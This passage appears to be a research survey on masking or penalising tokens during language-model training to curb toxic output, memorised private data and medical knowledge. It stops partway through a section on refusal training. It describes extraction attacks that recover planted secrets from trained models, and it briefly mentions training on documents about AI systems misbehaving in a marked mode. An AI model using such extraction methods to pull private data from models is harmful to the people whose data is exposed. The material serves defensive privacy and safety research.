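DPO, SafeCoder and its 2025 successor also need two versions of a text with the same beginning. Web pages rarely come in such pairs. An abusive comment has no polite version that shows which words to change, so the alternatives in a pretraining loss have to come from other documents. Code repositories are an exception because their histories often include a function's code before and after a fix. A developer could apply a masked loss to those pairs during pretraining, although He and colleagues tested theirs only in instruction tuning.

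## Masking or penalising toxic sentences in continued pretraining

Wang and colleagues tested both loss masking, which the 2023 comparison had left out, and the unlikelihood loss on a model with about a billion parameters. Heavy filtering tends to make models worse at recognising abuse, so they asked whether a model could learn to recognise toxic text without learning to write it.

### Replaying the end of a training run

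Wang and colleagues used OLMo 1B because its developers published its checkpoints and training data, and its corpus, Dolma, had already been through a toxicity filter. They loaded checkpoint 737 and repeated the last 1,020 training steps, about 4 billion tokens, with the original settings. They replaced some of the documents in that stretch with 212 million tokens of Reddit documents from 2023 that fail Dolma's filter, about 5% of the total.

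The classifier used in Dolma's filter scored each Reddit sentence for toxicity from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues divided the sentences into three bands by score and compared five ways of treating them.

| Model | Below 0.0001 (97M tokens) | 0.0001 to 0.99 (81M tokens) | Above 0.99 (34M tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (the published OLMo 1B) | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Low-risk text only | Ordinary loss | Absent | Absent |
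| Plain training | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss |
| Masking | Ordinary loss | Masked | Masked |
| Unlikelihood | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Unlikelihood loss |

They ran each new training method three times, with different data orders and different selections of Reddit documents.

The masking and unlikelihood runs differ both in their loss on the most toxic sentences and in their treatment of the middle band of doubtful sentences. The unlikelihood model trained with the ordinary loss on 81 million tokens in that band, which the masking model received only as context. A run that masked the doubtful sentences and penalised the most toxic ones would have shown what the penalty adds to masking.

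The replayed stretch is also very short, about 0.14% of OLMo's training if the checkpoints are evenly spaced, whereas the shortest continued run in the 2023 study covered the last 10%. Wang and colleagues chose this design to save computing time and leave training from scratch to future work. Their results show how a small amount of toxic text affects a nearly finished model.

### Recognising toxicity and writing it

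Wang and colleagues measured the toxicity of the models' writing by giving them 2,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts and scoring the continuations with Perspective API. To measure how well the models recognise toxicity, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the activations in a model's last layer, on 8,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and tested it on 2,000 others. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

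Plain training produced by far the most toxic output. The control's output was the least toxic, but its probe score was the worst. Training on the low-risk Reddit sentences did not improve recognition, so familiarity with Reddit alone is not enough. The masking and unlikelihood models both recognised toxicity better than the plainly trained model and produced much less of it, so plain training is not on the Pareto frontier.

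The most informative comparison is between the masked model and the low-risk model. Both were trained with the ordinary loss on the same kind of sentences, and neither was trained to predict the toxic ones. The main difference is that the masked model had the toxic sentences in its context when it predicted the text after them. Its better probe score is therefore good evidence that a model can learn about toxic text from having it in context.

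Some of the unlikelihood model's gain in probe score over plain training may come from the classifier's judgments and not from a deeper understanding of abuse. To lower its loss, the unlikelihood model has to treat marked sentences differently from the rest, which trains it directly to detect what the classifier marks. Plain training uses no labels.

The toxicity measure probably misses some toxic text because Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. If a model gives an insult a probability of 0.40 and a harmless word 0.45, greedy decoding never produces the insult, while ordinary sampling would produce it 40% of the time. A loss that moves toxic words from first to second place will therefore look more effective under greedy decoding than it would to users who see sampled text.

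They also varied the amount of toxic text, adding between 20 million and 320 million tokens to runs of a billion tokens. Adding more improved recognition in both the plainly trained and the masked models, but it also raised output toxicity, though much less with masking. Masking and unlikelihood were both on the frontier at small amounts, and masking was better at large ones. Each setting had only one run, so small differences between neighbouring settings mean little.

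An ideal masked model would never generate a sentence that the classifier marks, however many it saw in training, so the rise needs an explanation. The classifier may miss some toxic sentences, which the model then trains on as usual. Another possible explanation is that people often answer abuse with hostility mild enough to fall below the classifier's threshold. The model would learn to write such replies, and Perspective API may score them as toxic.

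The advantage remained after Wang and colleagues fine-tuned every model for one pass over 150,000 examples of instructions and answers. Recognition improved in all of them, and the masking and unlikelihood models stayed on the frontier. The researchers did not test resistance to adversarial prompts or to fine-tuning intended to bring the toxicity back.

This matters for their argument against conditional training, that anyone with the model's weights could manipulate the labels to bring back the bad text. Neither their experiment nor the 2023 comparison included both methods, so neither shows which gives the better trade-off.

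### What false positives cost

The main disadvantage of the unlikelihood loss appears in perplexity on ordinary text. All four newly trained models had almost the same perplexity on unseen Dolma documents (10.82 or 10.83), but their perplexity differed on unseen, non-toxic Reddit documents.

| Model | Perplexity on non-toxic Reddit text | Change in loss per token from control |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 18.78 | 0 |
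| Low-risk text only | 17.19 | −0.088 |
| Plain training | 17.41 | −0.076 |
| Masking | 17.14 | −0.091 |
| Unlikelihood | 17.91 | −0.047 |

Training on Reddit text improved every model's predictions of Reddit text. The unlikelihood model improved only about half as much as the masked one, even though it was trained with the ordinary loss on almost twice as many Reddit tokens (178 million against 97 million). The penalty cancelled much of the benefit, although it covered only 34 million tokens, less than 1% of the run.

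The earlier formula for wrongly marked words suggests why. Sentences scoring above 0.99 contain 16% of the Reddit tokens. If a harmless word is the correct next word 99% of the time in some Reddit context, and 16% of its occurrences fall in such sentences, unlimited training with the unlikelihood loss would lower its probability from 0.99 to about 0.83, while masking would leave it at 0.99. The real run was far too short to reach that point, but the penalty pushes the probability down from the start.

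This can happen even when the classifier labels every sentence correctly, because an abusive sentence's label also covers its harmless words. Classifier errors add to the damage. Wang and colleagues blame these errors for the slightly worse results they got when they extended the penalty to the doubtful band.

Plain training also did slightly worse on clean Reddit text than training on the low-risk sentences alone, although it used more than twice as much Reddit text. A model that learns to predict abuse assigns somewhat less probability to polite text. Masking avoided both problems. Its small lead over low-risk training is within the margins Wang and colleagues report, so it shows only that the toxic sentences did no harm as context.

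### Choosing the tokens to penalise

A more selective penalty should do less damage. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) selects the tokens to penalise by their estimated effect on the model. An influence function estimates how the probability of some output would change if training gave slightly more weight to an example. *IF-GUIDE* uses one to estimate how much each training token raises the probability of a set of toxic continuations, then subtracts the token's effect on harmless ones, because punctuation and words like "the" influence both kinds of text. It penalises about 2% of all tokens, starting with the documents where high-scoring tokens are densest and including the immediate neighbours of each high-scoring token.

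Their penalty is plain gradient ascent on the selected tokens, with the ordinary loss on the rest. They report that it made models of up to 2.8 billion parameters up to ten times less toxic than ordinary training did, with little loss of fluency. Gradient ascent severely degraded models in the unlearning experiments, so this result suggests that an unbounded penalty is less dangerous when ordinary text makes up 98% of the training tokens.

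Coalson and colleagues argue that removing harmful tokens is not enough and that training must also penalise them. Their evidence is an experiment in which they removed whole documents. Dropping the half of the data with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by 33% and worsened perplexity by 21%. But they chose those documents with the standard influence method, which they say is bad at finding toxic data, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if they masked the 2% of tokens that their improved method selects. They also used Detoxify both to choose the toxic examples and to grade the finished models, which favours a method that learns what Detoxify classifies as toxic.

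Selection also takes a lot of computation. Scoring a billion tokens with a billion-parameter model takes 145 hours on one high-end GPU. Scoring with a 160-million-parameter model and using other shortcuts reduces this to 7.5 hours.

### Learning about authors without naming them

With exact labels, the unlikelihood loss does not penalise any tokens by mistake. The fine-tuning test with invented authors comes close to this case, because only the name tokens were marked. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as naming someone if it contained the first or last name of any author in the set, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the facts were right.

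| Training | Answers with a name | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary loss | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masking | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

Unlikelihood suppressed names slightly better than masking here and was about as accurate. On Reddit, where the labels covered whole sentences, it did worse than masking on ordinary text. The theory predicts this difference, but the names experiment fine-tuned a model on a few hundred examples, while the Reddit experiment continued pretraining on billions of tokens.

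Training the model to avoid the names also reduced how much it learned. Ordinary training raised the share of fully correct answers by 24.7 points, and masking raised it by 17.3, or 70% as much. Part of this gap may be unavoidable, because a model that doesn't write names will fail any question whose answer is a name. Part may come from errors by the judge, which Wang and colleagues checked against their own judgments on only 15 answers.

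They present the test as a stand-in for copyrighted material, which a developer might want a model to know about but not reproduce. The sample answers show that the protection is narrow. When asked how critics had received one author, the model trained with the unlikelihood loss repeated most of a sentence from its training data almost word for word, leaving out the author's name. Neither loss prevents a model from copying unmarked text, so protecting a book this way would require marking the passages themselves, which would leave fewer tokens to learn from.

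### Tokens as targets and as context

Both of Wang and colleagues' experiments rely on each token having two roles in training. It is a target when the model learns to predict it, and context when the model uses it to predict later tokens. Masking removes only the target role. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the two roles separately in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* and found a case where masking does not help.

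The researchers replaced about 10% of the tokens in a corpus with wrong ones. In some runs the wrong tokens appeared only as targets, in others only as context, and in others as both. They measured the damage as the increase in loss on clean held-out text compared with a model trained on the clean corpus. Some replacements were random tokens from anywhere in the vocabulary. Others were predictable, meaning plausible words that a small language model had ranked between 10th and 50th for that position. In "the doctor listened to her heart and heard a murmur", for example, a random replacement for "heart" might be "parliament" and a predictable one "story".

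Predictable replacements did less damage than random ones when used as targets, since a model that learns to write "story" there is less wrong than one that learns to write "parliament". They did more damage when used as context, plausibly because a model can learn to ignore a word that obviously doesn't belong, whereas "story" looks normal, so the model learns a false connection between it and the murmur. The pattern held in a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, in newer models of up to 1.7 billion parameters trained from scratch, and in continued pretraining of existing models.

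Yuan and colleagues then supposed that a developer knows exactly which tokens are wrong and tried two remedies on the predictable replacements. One was to mask the loss on those tokens. The other was a reliability flag, a small learned vector added to each token's input representation that marks it as reliable or unreliable. The flag leaves the loss unchanged, and at test time every token has the reliable version. The share of damage recovered is

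$$\frac{V_{\text{noisy}}-V_{\text{remedy}}}{V_{\text{noisy}}-V_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $V$ is the held-out loss. If clean training gave a loss of 3.00 and noisy training 3.10, a remedy that brought it down to 3.06 would recover 40%.

| Model | Masking | Reliability flag |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, about 1 billion tokens | −13% | 39% |
| SmolLM2, about 3 billion tokens | −0.3% | 41% |

Masking recovered none of the damage and made the GPT-2 model slightly worse. It removed about a tenth of the training targets without supplying the correct words. The flag worked because the model could use it in later predictions. When Yuan and colleagues put the same flag on randomly chosen tokens in GPT-2, it recovered none of the damage, so the benefit came from identifying which tokens were wrong.

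### When the two results agree

The results conflict only if masking is expected to fix bad text in general. Wang and colleagues wanted to stop a model from writing certain text, which depends on what the model is trained to predict. Yuan and colleagues wanted a model to predict clean text well despite errors in the corpus, and most of the damage from predictable errors came from their presence in the context.

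Toxic sentences and replacement words also differ in how they relate to the text that follows. Replies to a toxic sentence on Reddit are real responses to it, so a model that reads it learns something true about how people talk, whereas a replacement word has no such connection to the next sentence. Yuan and colleagues tested this with four sets of replacements that varied in how well they fitted the text before and after them. Making a replacement fit the preceding text better slightly reduced the damage it did as context if it also fitted the following text, and increased the damage if it didn't.

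Masking should therefore work for a slur in a novel but do little about a word that a scanner has misread as another plausible word. It may also do little about text written by other language models. Yuan and colleagues had a model continue human passages for 32 tokens and then resumed the human text. The loss on the first resumed token rose by 8.7 to 9.6, compared with 6.4 after 32 random tokens. If the generated tokens were masked, the model would still train on the high-loss human token that follows them.

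Toxic text probably has some bad effects as context too, since a hostile thread can teach a model to reply to hostility with hostility. A reliability flag might limit this, but it couldn't replace the mask, because the model reads a token's flag only after predicting the token, so the ordinary loss would still train it to write insults. Conditional training places its label before the sentence, so the label can affect how the model predicts the sentence's tokens. A developer could combine a mask on toxic sentences with a flag for the predictions that follow them, though neither study tried it.

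Masked tokens stay visible to the model as context, which is a problem when a developer wants to remove a field of knowledge or protect private details. *Surprise Masking* (2026) notes that masking therefore gives no formal privacy guarantee.

### Masking the marker and not the text

Some newer methods train on harmful text with the ordinary loss and mask only a marker placed near it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) puts a special token before hazardous sentences about biology during continued pretraining. Later fine-tuning taught the model to answer hazardous questions after the token and refuse them without it. In a 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy on a test of hazardous biology fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, while general scores fell from 79.7 to 74.2. These figures reflect both the pretraining and the fine-tuning, so they don't measure the effect of the marked text alone.

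O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about AI systems misbehaving in a specially named mode, and masked the loss wherever the model had to predict the mode's marker. After later training on harmful advice, this model was markedly safer than an otherwise identical model trained without the mask, and slightly more capable. The researchers can't explain why, but one possibility is that an unmasked model learns to predict the marker and so to put itself in the mode where misbehaviour is normal.

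## Masking private text during training

A classifier can detect toxicity from a sentence's words alone. Leaked phone numbers are harder to detect, because a number is a leak only if it belongs to a real person and the model learned it from training data instead of making it up. Tests for private text therefore measure what a model has memorised, and masking methods designed for private text don't need a preference score.

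### Measures of leakage

The most controlled experiments plant a secret, called a canary, in the training text so that researchers know exactly what the network has seen. *The Secret Sharer* (2018), for example, added a sentence with a social security number to 5 megabytes of training text.

| Measure | Procedure | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction from a revealed prefix | Give the model the start of a private value and sample continuations | Can someone who knows part of a secret get the rest? |
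| Memorised passages | Give the model the start of a training passage and compare its continuation with the original | Does the model reproduce long texts word for word? |
| Rate of detected personal data | Sample text from the model and run a detector on it | How often does the model write something that looks personal? |

Different tests for leaks of private text can give conflicting results. A model that never writes a phone number unprompted may still complete one from its first seven digits, and a model that often writes invented names and addresses has a high detection rate even though it reveals no one's private information.

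Results also depend on what the attacker knows. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three attackers. The first knows nothing about the training data, the second has a training sentence with the name blanked out, and the third also has a list of candidate names.

A model that completes an email address correctly may be guessing, since it can often work out the address from a person's name and their employer's web domain in the prompt. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, gave multilingual models the 100 tokens that preceded each email address or phone number in their training data. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. On average, the prompt already contained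 a string matching 90% of each recovered address, compared with 50% for the addresses the model missed. When they counted only details that overlapped little with the prompt, recovery fell almost to zero.

Canaries avoid some of this uncertainty but introduce other sources of it. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to rewrite emails that ended in an invented four-digit code. When the input included the code, the model learned to copy it and could not recall it later without the input, even after extensive repetition. When the input hid the code, the model had to memorize it, and recall could become reliable. Codes that appeared twice left a clear trace when the training data also contained codes that appeared up to 64 times, but none when every code appeared twice. A leakage rate from one canary experiment is therefore a poor estimate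 of the rate for other private data.

### The Goldfish loss

An early masking method against memorisation, from *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024), skipped the loss on about one token in every $k$, usually one in three or four, regardless of what the text contained. A model reciting a passage would have to guess the skipped tokens and would soon depart from the original.

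One masking rule computes a hash, a fixed scrambling function, of the 13 tokens before each position and leaves the position out of the loss if the result falls in the lowest $1/k$ of the range. The same 13 tokens therefore always give the same decision. If tokens were masked at random, the model could still learn a repeated passage, because each token would be unmasked in some of the copies. In theory, too, random masks leave the optimum of the loss unchanged. The hash masks every continuation of certain contexts, so the model's predictions there depend on what it learned from other contexts.

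Hans and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.999 to each memorised token and 0.95 to each skipped token. With $k=3$, its chance of reproducing 256 tokens exactly falls from 77% to 1%. For 16 tokens the chance falls only from 98% to 75%, so the method protects a book chapter much better than a phone number.

The researchers tested the Goldfish loss by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 Wikipedia articles for 100 passes. The model memorised 84 of the articles with the ordinary loss and none with the Goldfish loss at $k=4$. Benchmark scores hardly changed, but a model trained with the Goldfish loss needed 26.7 billion tokens to get as many training targets as an ordinary model gets from 20 billion. The researchers offered no guarantee against memorisation, and one attack could still often be used to tell whether a given article had been in the training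 data.

Later projects used the method on larger models. *Apertus* (2025) reports that open models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters recalled books that had appeared up to 128 times in training no better than unseen ones. The exceptions were 22 of 10,672 test passages, all from works that exist online in many versions, such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays. One extra line break changes the hash, so training skips different tokens in each version and the model eventually learns all the tokens.

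### Masking tokens by surprise

Riya Tyagi and colleagues at OpenAI look for the private text itself in *Surprise Masking*. They score the training data with a reference model, a publicly available model that never saw the private data. A random password is very improbable under such a model, whereas ordinary code is not. For a window of $n$ neighbouring tokens that starts at position $i$, the surprise $S_i$ is the average negative log-probability under the reference model:

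$$S_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{u=i}^{i+n-1}\log\frac{1}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_u\mid x_{<u})}$$

The method selects every window with $S_i\ge\tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold. In the simplest version, training skips the loss on every token in a selected window. For private values, Tyagi and colleagues used overlapping four-token windows and skipped the loss on a token only if all four windows containing it were selected.

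The table uses an invented line of code that stores a password. The example assumes the code before and after is predictable. A window starts at every token, and the last two columns count the selected windows that contain each token.

| Token | Probability under the reference model | Surprise | Selected windows, τ = 2.5 | Selected windows, τ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recovery | 0.05 | 3.00 | 1 | 0 |
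| = | 0.9 | 0.11 | 2 | 0 |
| " | 0.8 | 0.22 | 3 | 1 |
| tw | 0.001 | 6.91 | **4** | 2 |
| LT | 0.002 | 6.21 | **4** | 3 |
| Hf | 0.001 | 6.91 | **4** | **4** |
| ZL | 0.001 | 6.91 | **4** | **4** |
| fJ | 0.002 | 6.21 | **4** | 3 |
| " | 0.05 | 3.00 | 3 | 2 |
| (new line) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2 | 1 |
| def | 0.3 | 1.20 | 1 | 0 |

The window from "recovery" to "tw" has an average surprise of (3.00 + 0.11 + 0.22 + 6.91)/4 = 2.56, so the lower threshold selects it. At $\tau=2.5$, the rule masks exactly the five tokens of the password (in bold). The simplest version would have masked the whole excerpt. At $\tau=4$, the rule masks only the two middle tokens, so the model trains on the rest of the password.

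A final step extends the mask to exact repeats of a selected string, because a reference model can predict a password's second occurrence in a file by copying the first, making the second unsurprising. Tyagi and colleagues extended masks to all documents from the same invented person. A developer with real data may not know which documents come from the same person.

### Extraction in fine-tuning and pretraining

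To make learning easy to measure, Tyagi and colleagues used a coding library released after the training cutoff of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the model solved none of their tasks with the library. They wrote 11,250 training chats about it and put one invented private value into each of 10,000 assistant answers, using 100 different values in 100 chats each. They also used GPT-OSS-20B as the reference model.

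The attacker had roughly the first three quarters of a value and sampled 128 continuations. A value counted as extracted if any continuation matched the hidden part after edits to at most 35% of its tokens. The table shows the percentage of values extracted after fine-tuning.

| Private tokens masked in training | Usernames | File paths | Account IDs | Recovery credentials | All values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
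| None | 9.3 | 94.7 | 86.7 | 74.7 | 66.3 |
| 79% | 1.3 | 36.0 | 41.3 | 6.7 | 21.3 |
| 98% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 0.0 | 2.3 |

Masking four fifths of the private tokens still left more than a third of the file paths and account IDs extractable. The number of attempts also mattered. A single sample per value extracted 24.7% of them from the unmasked model. This is a reason to distrust tests that use only greedy decoding. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) gives an example in which greedy decoding departed from a training passage after 36 tokens because the correct next token was only the second most probable. Sampling would have produced the whole passage 16% of the time.

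As a control, masking the same number of tokens at random left extraction between 66% and 80%, so the method's improvement came from which tokens it masked. In a second control, an oracle that used the labels from when the private values were planted to mask exactly those values reduced extraction to zero, so the attacker's guesses from the revealed part can't explain the 66%. This answers the objection that Luo and colleagues raise against similar tests.

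The fine-tuned models kept their coding ability. With the strongest masking, the model solved 66.9% of the tasks in at least one of five attempts, compared with 60.6% without masking. The standard errors were 2 and 4 points, so the gain may be noise. The library was new to the reference model too, so this is some evidence that the method can distinguish secrets from useful unfamiliar code.

Dropping every chat that contained a surprising token protected privacy as well as the loss mask did, but the model was far worse at coding. Only 293 chats remained, and the model solved 28% of the tasks after about 77 passes over them. Another run hid the masked tokens from the model's context as well as excluding them from the loss. The extraction rate was 4%, no better than with the loss mask alone, so leaving secrets in the context did no visible harm in this test. Each of these two results comes from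 a single run.

In their pretraining experiment, Tyagi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters from random weights. The extraction rate was 97% without masking, 18% at an intermediate threshold, 2% at the strictest, and above 90% with random masking. Every model first trained without masks on 250 million tokens, mostly web text but with some of the private code, and then made ten passes over the code with masks. The experiment therefore resembles continued pretraining on a small, heavily repeated dataset more than ordinary pretraining, where most personal details appear once or a few times.

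In both settings, the Goldfish loss reduced extraction but considerably lowered coding performance. Whether it skips a token depends on the 13 preceding tokens, so when a short secret appears in many different files, it skips different parts of the secret each time.

### A user's coding style

A person's habits can identify them even when no single detail is private. Tyagi and colleagues gave each of ten invented users a harmless quirk, such as ending every statement with a semicolon or doubling every pair of brackets, and applied it to 400 programs per user. They measured how often at least one of five new solutions showed the quirk.

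Surprise masking ranks each two-token window against up to 64 neighbours instead of using one threshold for the whole dataset, because the surprise of individual style edits varies with the code around them. In fine-tuning, the quirks appeared in 23.6% of tasks without masking, 8.5% with random masking and 1.3% with surprise masking, close to the oracle's 1.0%. The model solved 35.0% of coding tasks without masking and 38.3% with it. Stricter settings reduced the quirks only slightly further and cut the share of solved tasks to 20.6% and then 13.9%.

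The harm from masking was clearer in pretraining on the same programs. Surprise masking lowered the rate of quirks from 32% to between 4% and 8%, but raised the loss on correct solutions from 1.20 to about 1.33, a 13% increase in perplexity. Random masking raised the loss slightly less, but only lowered the rate to 14–15%. The oracle didn't raise the loss, so the damage came from useful code that surprise masking hid by mistake.

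### Trained detectors

A developer could instead mask whatever a trained detector finds. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier with 1.5 billion parameters that labels tokens in eight categories, including names of private people, account numbers and passwords. On the planted values, masking its detections preserved coding ability but did little to prevent extraction. The model card lists credentials in new formats among the likely misses, and none of the eight categories covers file paths, which were the easiest values to extract. The filter also did nothing about coding quirks, which it doesn't classify as personal data.

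The order reverses on PIIBench, a collection of texts with 82 types of personal information marked. The table compares F1 scores for finding the marked characters.

| Method | F1 on PIIBench |
|---|---|
| Surprise masking | 0.280 |
| Surprise masking with a prompt describing what to remove | 0.286 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter, default setting | 0.325 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter, tuned threshold | 0.513 |
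| Fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier | 0.785 |

Surprise masking performs even worse than its scores suggest, because about 16% of the characters in the test set are personal data, so masking every character would give an F1 of 0.274. Names, dates and cities are common words, so a reference model rarely assigns them low probability, but it does assign low probability to much harmless text.

Credentials in real code fall in between. Surprise ranks a random credential character above a random other character 90% of the time, but the F1 is only 0.471, because credentials are rare and any threshold that catches most of them also masks a lot of ordinary code. This score was better than those of two rule-based scanners and worse than the Privacy Filter's. False alarms matter less in training than in cleaning a dataset for release, since a model may not need the masked code. But masking during training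 leaves the text in the dataset, where anyone with access can read it, and masking individual tokens doesn't address facts that identify a person only in combination. When Tyagi and colleagues removed surprising text from life stories, an attacker still identified 90% of the people, compared with 45% when the Privacy Filter chose a similar amount of text to remove.

### What the results can't guarantee

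The extraction results come from invented values that each appeared 100 times, which makes memorisation easy to measure but unlike that of most real secrets. The tests also used only one coding library, and the thresholds were chosen on labelled examples built the same way as the training data. The attacker had part of each value but none of the surrounding code, so the attack could have been stronger in that respect.

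Tyagi and colleagues do prove a bound for the simplest version of the method. If a span of $m$ tokens escapes masking with windows of length $n$, its probability under the reference model is at least

$$\exp\!\left(-n\tau\left\lceil\frac{m}{n}\right\rceil\right)$$

With $n=4$ and $\tau=2.5$, an unmasked span of four tokens has a probability of at least $e^{-10}$, or one in 22,000. Someone without access to the trained model could therefore expect to produce it by sampling from the public model about 22,000 times. For eight tokens the bound is one in 485 million, which gives little reassurance. The bound doesn't cover the version that requires all four windows to agree, which produced the main results. It also doesn't limit how readily the trained model will repeat an unmasked span.

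Differential privacy adds noise during training to guarantee that no single record changes the model much. Yet Lukas and colleagues found that GPT-2 models fine-tuned with it on text such as law cases and emails still leaked about 3% of the personal details. The guarantee covers individual records, so it may not protect an address that appears in many of them.

### Surprise, preference and the 2023 privacy result

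Surprise masking uses the same loss as toxic-sentence masking, but with a different score. A preference score estimates whether people would object to a text, while a surprise score measures how poorly a public model predicts it. A common insult scores low on both, but a correct, unfamiliar formula has high surprise and no one would object to it. Tests on other kinds of unwanted text confirm that the two scores can differ. Surprise separated bad medical advice from safer answers fairly well (an AUROC of 0.89), insecure from secure code weakly (0.66), and fabricated from real citations not at all (0.50).

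The detector that Korbak and colleagues used in 2023 to score private data penalises even the names of public figures, which a reference model would often predict easily. But the detector would also catch a private person's ordinary-looking name, which the reference model may predict too easily for it to be masked.

The larger difference is in the evaluation. The 2023 score counted detected items regardless of their origin, so a real person's card number copied from the corpus would have raised it no more than an invented person's name.

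The model may also have had little personal data to leak, because it had only 124 million parameters and documents sampled from the Pile probably repeat few personal details. Luo and colleagues' smallest model was more than four times as large, and it recovered only 0.23% of email addresses even when given the original text that preceded them. The 2023 result shows that conditional training and filtering made models write less text that looks like personal data, but not that they made training data harder to extract. The methods could rank differently on an extraction test.

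Conditional training would be the most vulnerable to extraction attacks, because the model still learns the private details in sentences with a bad label. The good label makes the model less likely to start such a sentence, but an attacker can start one by supplying the first half of a phone number. Document filtering let some private details past its threshold, and the model then trained on them more than once. Masking would have avoided both problems for the items the detector found. No published study has tested all of these losses with planted secrets.

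## Token filtering tested across model sizes

Rathi and Radford tried to keep language models from learning medicine without harming their knowledge of biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, which their models were too small to show. Medicine is harder to mask than a single string such as a leaked phone number, because it appears on millions of pages and a model can learn parts of it from pages about other subjects. The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, so the study also tests whether filtering becomes easier or harder as models grow.

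All the models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. When trained on ordinary web text, even the largest model did badly on medical exams, which left little for a filter to remove. Rathi and Radford compared document filtering with two token methods, loss masking and token removal. Token removal masks the loss and also replaces each masked token with a placeholder.

### Labelling tokens

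Nobody has labelled the individual tokens of a web corpus as medical or not, so Rathi and Radford made their own labels in three steps, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that represents a language model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features respond to a recognisable topic.

1. Rathi and Radford took an existing autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, and had another language model describe what each feature responds to. They kept 600 features with reliable descriptions about medicine.
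2. They labelled a token medical if at least two of these features responded to it far more strongly than usual (four standard deviations above their average).
3. They extended the label to any neighbouring token that activated at least one of the features, and repeated this until nothing changed.

The last step catches whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used these labels to train a smaller classifier on 8.2 million tokens. It combines two small language models, one that reads forwards and one that reads backwards, because the words after "virus" may show whether it refers to a disease or a computer program. On web pages, its F1 score against the autoencoder's labels was 0.894, compared with 0.812 for an off-the-shelf model with 395 million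 parameters.

The document classifier had a higher F1 score, 0.941, but filtering whole documents discards a lot of harmless text and still lets medical text through. The classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, and the autoencoder labeled only half of the tokens in those documents as medical. About 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token.

Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering by training models with 521 million parameters at thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of the tokens. Throughout this range, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology papers than document filtering did at the same loss on medical papers.

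### Compute slowdown

Differences in loss are hard to interpret, because a large increase in training compute lowers the loss only a little. Rathi and Radford convert them into compute. They train ordinary models of several sizes on unfiltered text and plot medical loss against compute. They then find the point on this curve where an ordinary model does as badly as the filtered one. If the filtered model used compute $C_f$ and the ordinary model needs only $C_b$ to reach the same loss, then

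$$\text{slowdown}=\frac{C_f}{C_b}$$

In an invented example, an ordinary model has a medical loss of 2.50, and each tenfold cut in compute divides the loss by 0.9. Its loss would be 2.78 with a tenth of the compute and 3.09 with a hundredth, so a filtered model with a loss of 3.09 has a slowdown of 100.

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown on medical text was more than 7,000 for token removal and about 30 for document filtering. In the invented example, a slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to a loss of 3.75, 50% higher than the ordinary model's. These models train on an amount of text proportional to their size, so compute grows with the square of the parameter count, and a slowdown of 7,000 means about 84 times fewer parameters and 84 times less text. The model trained with token removal predicts medical papers about as well as an ordinary model with 22 million parameters, and the document-filtered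 model about as well as one with 330 million. Since 22 million is well below the smallest size in the main series, the exact figure may depend on how far Rathi and Radford extended the baseline curve.

The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering, which is the basis for the claim that filtering becomes more effective with scale. Larger filtered models still had lower medical loss than smaller ones, but their loss fell more slowly with size than the ordinary models' loss did. If the filtered models' loss had stayed constant, the slowdown would have grown in proportion to the compute.

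Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues found the same pattern at larger sizes. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), they report that as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between those trained on filtered data and those trained on full data widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others.

### Exams and health questions

Measuring loss on medical text makes loss masking look more effective than it is, so Rathi and Radford also tested their 1.8-billion-parameter models on exam questions after some instruction tuning. On two medical exams, one from India and one from the United States, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. Token filtering lowered scores on the American exam more than document filtering did. Neither kind of filtering noticeably affected scores in mathematics, physics or the humanities, but token filtering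 slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine.

The models also answered common health questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. Token filtering reduced correct answers tenfold according to the paper's text, and up to twentyfold according to a caption. Many of the wrong answers were fluent. When asked how adults get botulism, the loss-masked model blamed bullying, peer pressure and social media. A model without medical knowledge is safer against misuse, but it can mislead ordinary users who ask about symptoms, so it also needs to learn to decline such questions.

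### Training the filtered models to refuse

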